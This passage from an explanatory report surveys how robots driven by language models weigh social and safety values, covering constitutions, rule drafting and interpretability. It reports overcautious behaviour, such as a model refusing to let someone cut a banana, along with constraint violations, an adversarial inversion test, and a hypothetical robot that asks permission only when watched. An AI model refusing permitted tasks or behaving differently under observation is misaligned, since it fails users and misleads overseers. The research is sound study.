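Wang and colleagues also tested whether models adjust to what people are doing. When a robot had to bring a resident some water, nine out of ten models chose to talk to the resident, whether the resident was waiting for the water or on the phone. Other mistakes were overly cautious, such as knocking before entering an empty office. A model that protects secrets well may still misjudge when to interrupt people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at protecting the hidden object, picked the action people had rated most appropriate in only 45 per cent of these scenes, compared with 65 per cent for Qwen3.5.

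Physical safety has received more attention. According to *ARC* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each broke at least 30 per cent of the constraints in a test that combined the limits of a robot's body with physics and images. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced the test, reports that further training improved compliance. The model card for the planner in Parada's system, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports significant gains in following safety instructions, but says users should not rely on the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare. A robot that complies better with limits on force or reach may be no better at noticing that it has embarrassed someone.

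### Letting a model draft the rules

A language model can also help a user write down a ranking instead of supplying one through its own choices. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which the user describes a planning problem and names general principles, such as privacy or doing good. A language model turns these into rules for that problem and explains why it proposed each one. The user then edits the rules and rates how important each ethical feature in them is, such as dishonesty, from 1 to 5. The language model translates the result into code, which the user can correct, and an ordinary planner searches for the optimal plan. The program shows this plan beside the one the planner would have chosen without the rules.

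The planner treats the rules as action costs, so the importance ratings from 1 to 5 are weights. Suppose Walter needs 10 minutes to finish if it helps Oscar unasked and 12 if it asks first, and each rating point adds a cost equal to one minute. If the user rates "takes over a colleague's work" at 3, helping unasked costs 13, so Walter asks. At a rating of 1, it costs 11, so Walter helps without asking. The language model writes the rule for the user, but the user still has to decide how much Oscar's pride matters relative to time.

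In an earlier evaluation of the method, the generated rules scored 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning between sentences, and the model succeeded in generating code 82.2 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional. Neither figure shows that a rule is right. Similarity measures can also rate two sentences as similar when one contains a "not" that the other lacks, an important difference in a rule. The user's review is therefore essential, but it requires some knowledge of planning code, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge most intended users will not have. For example, a nurse could probably judge whether a rule about privacy was sensible, but not whether the code expressed it.

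### Robot constitutions

A written constitution is a list of rules, in ordinary language rather than code, that the designer places at the start of the model's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated many such lists automatically. They had AI models add something dangerous, such as a chainsaw on a table, to photographs of homes and offices. A model then proposed rules to prevent harm in each altered scene. Another program merged the rules, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones. A model amended a rule by looking for a situation in which following it would be wrong, then rewriting the rule to cover that situation.

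They tested the constitutions by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro whether particular instructions broke the rules, then comparing its answers with people's judgements of whether those instructions were undesirable. They repeated the test in an "adversary" mode, which told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. The table shows how often the model agreed with people.

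| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues' headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the two modes. In normal use, the best constitution on this measure improved agreement by only about four percentage points. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the question, since a model without a constitution had to judge desirability directly. The constitution "Do no harm" reached 86.3 per cent. Most of the agreement in normal mode therefore comes from what the model had already learned. The long constitution helps far more when something has corrupted the model's judgement, because a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" needs little interpretation. But at about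 300,000 characters, it is too long for most people to check.

The tests mainly concern injuries and other hazards, but some of the generated rules would apply to Walter. One list requires a robot to get consent before taking any action, to avoid causing distress, and to deal with potential problems on its own initiative. The first rule supports asking Oscar, the second supports leaving him alone if the question would embarrass him, and the third supports picking up the balls. The list doesn't rank the three rules, so the model still has to. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their constitutions may contain conflicts, and leave better ways of finding and resolving them to future work.

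Some rules also need common sense to apply. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because one rule protected fragile items, and objected to cutting an egg because another protected living things. Sermanet and colleagues count the first as a mistake and the second as a moral question that people disagree about. They think people should review and edit every constitution, and that those who vote on its rules should represent the place where the robot will work.

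### Checking and changing the ranking

Suppose Oscar complains that Walter took over his work without asking. If Walter uses the weighted sum from the earlier table, a technician can see that the weight on dignity is 0.1 and calculate how far to raise it so that Walter asks first. A learned planner has no such weight to look up. The technician can ask the model for its reasons, but it generates that explanation like any other text, so the explanation may not describe what produced the choice. A better check is to run the model on many versions of the same situation, changing one detail at a time. This can reveal, for example, that Walter asks only when Oscar is watching, provided someone thinks to test for that.

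Researchers are also trying to read priorities from a model's internal activity. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) studied five language models that answered requests in which two values conflicted, such as honesty and helpfulness. They used a model's internal activity to calculate a score meant to predict which value its answer would favour. For three conflicts that the score had been trained on, it could often predict that an answer would break the stated priority before the model had written a word. When one answer broke the priority and another kept it, the score ranked the two correctly 79 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 70 per cent for a program that used only the text.

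Che and Wu could also push one model's answers towards either value by altering its internal activity. This suggests that people may eventually be able to inspect and adjust a learned ranking. But the models were answering written questions, not controlling robots, and the method was less reliable for conflicts between protective values such as privacy and honesty. The score also depends on the particular request, so it is not a fixed weight like the one the technician looked up.

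Even with explicit weights, part of the calculation is hidden. The technician knows that dignity counts for 0.1, but the sum also includes a score for how badly unrequested help would hurt Oscar, and that score would probably come from a learned model. If the model wrongly estimates that Oscar won't mind, raising the weight will not protect him. A learned planner also has an advantage, because it may take account of something the designer forgot, such as Oscar's recent return from injury.

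Being able to see a number does not justify it either. If Oscar asks why his dignity counts for 0.1, "the programmer chose it" is a poor answer, though he can object and ask for a different number. He has less to argue with if a model learned the number from its training data, because nobody decided how he in particular should be treated. A written rule that he helped to choose, such as "ask Oscar before touching the orange balls unless the next team is about to lose time", gives him a reason he can recognise as his own.

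The designer can combine these methods by letting the learned model interpret the scene and suggest actions, while a separate filter enforces the agreed rules, much like the constraints described earlier. Sermanet and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for safety, in which an independent "safety brain" checks instructions before they reach the robot's body, though they have not built the full system. The filter would still depend on what the robot can detect, so it could much more reliably enforce a rule against continuing after Oscar has said no than a rule against making him feel useless.
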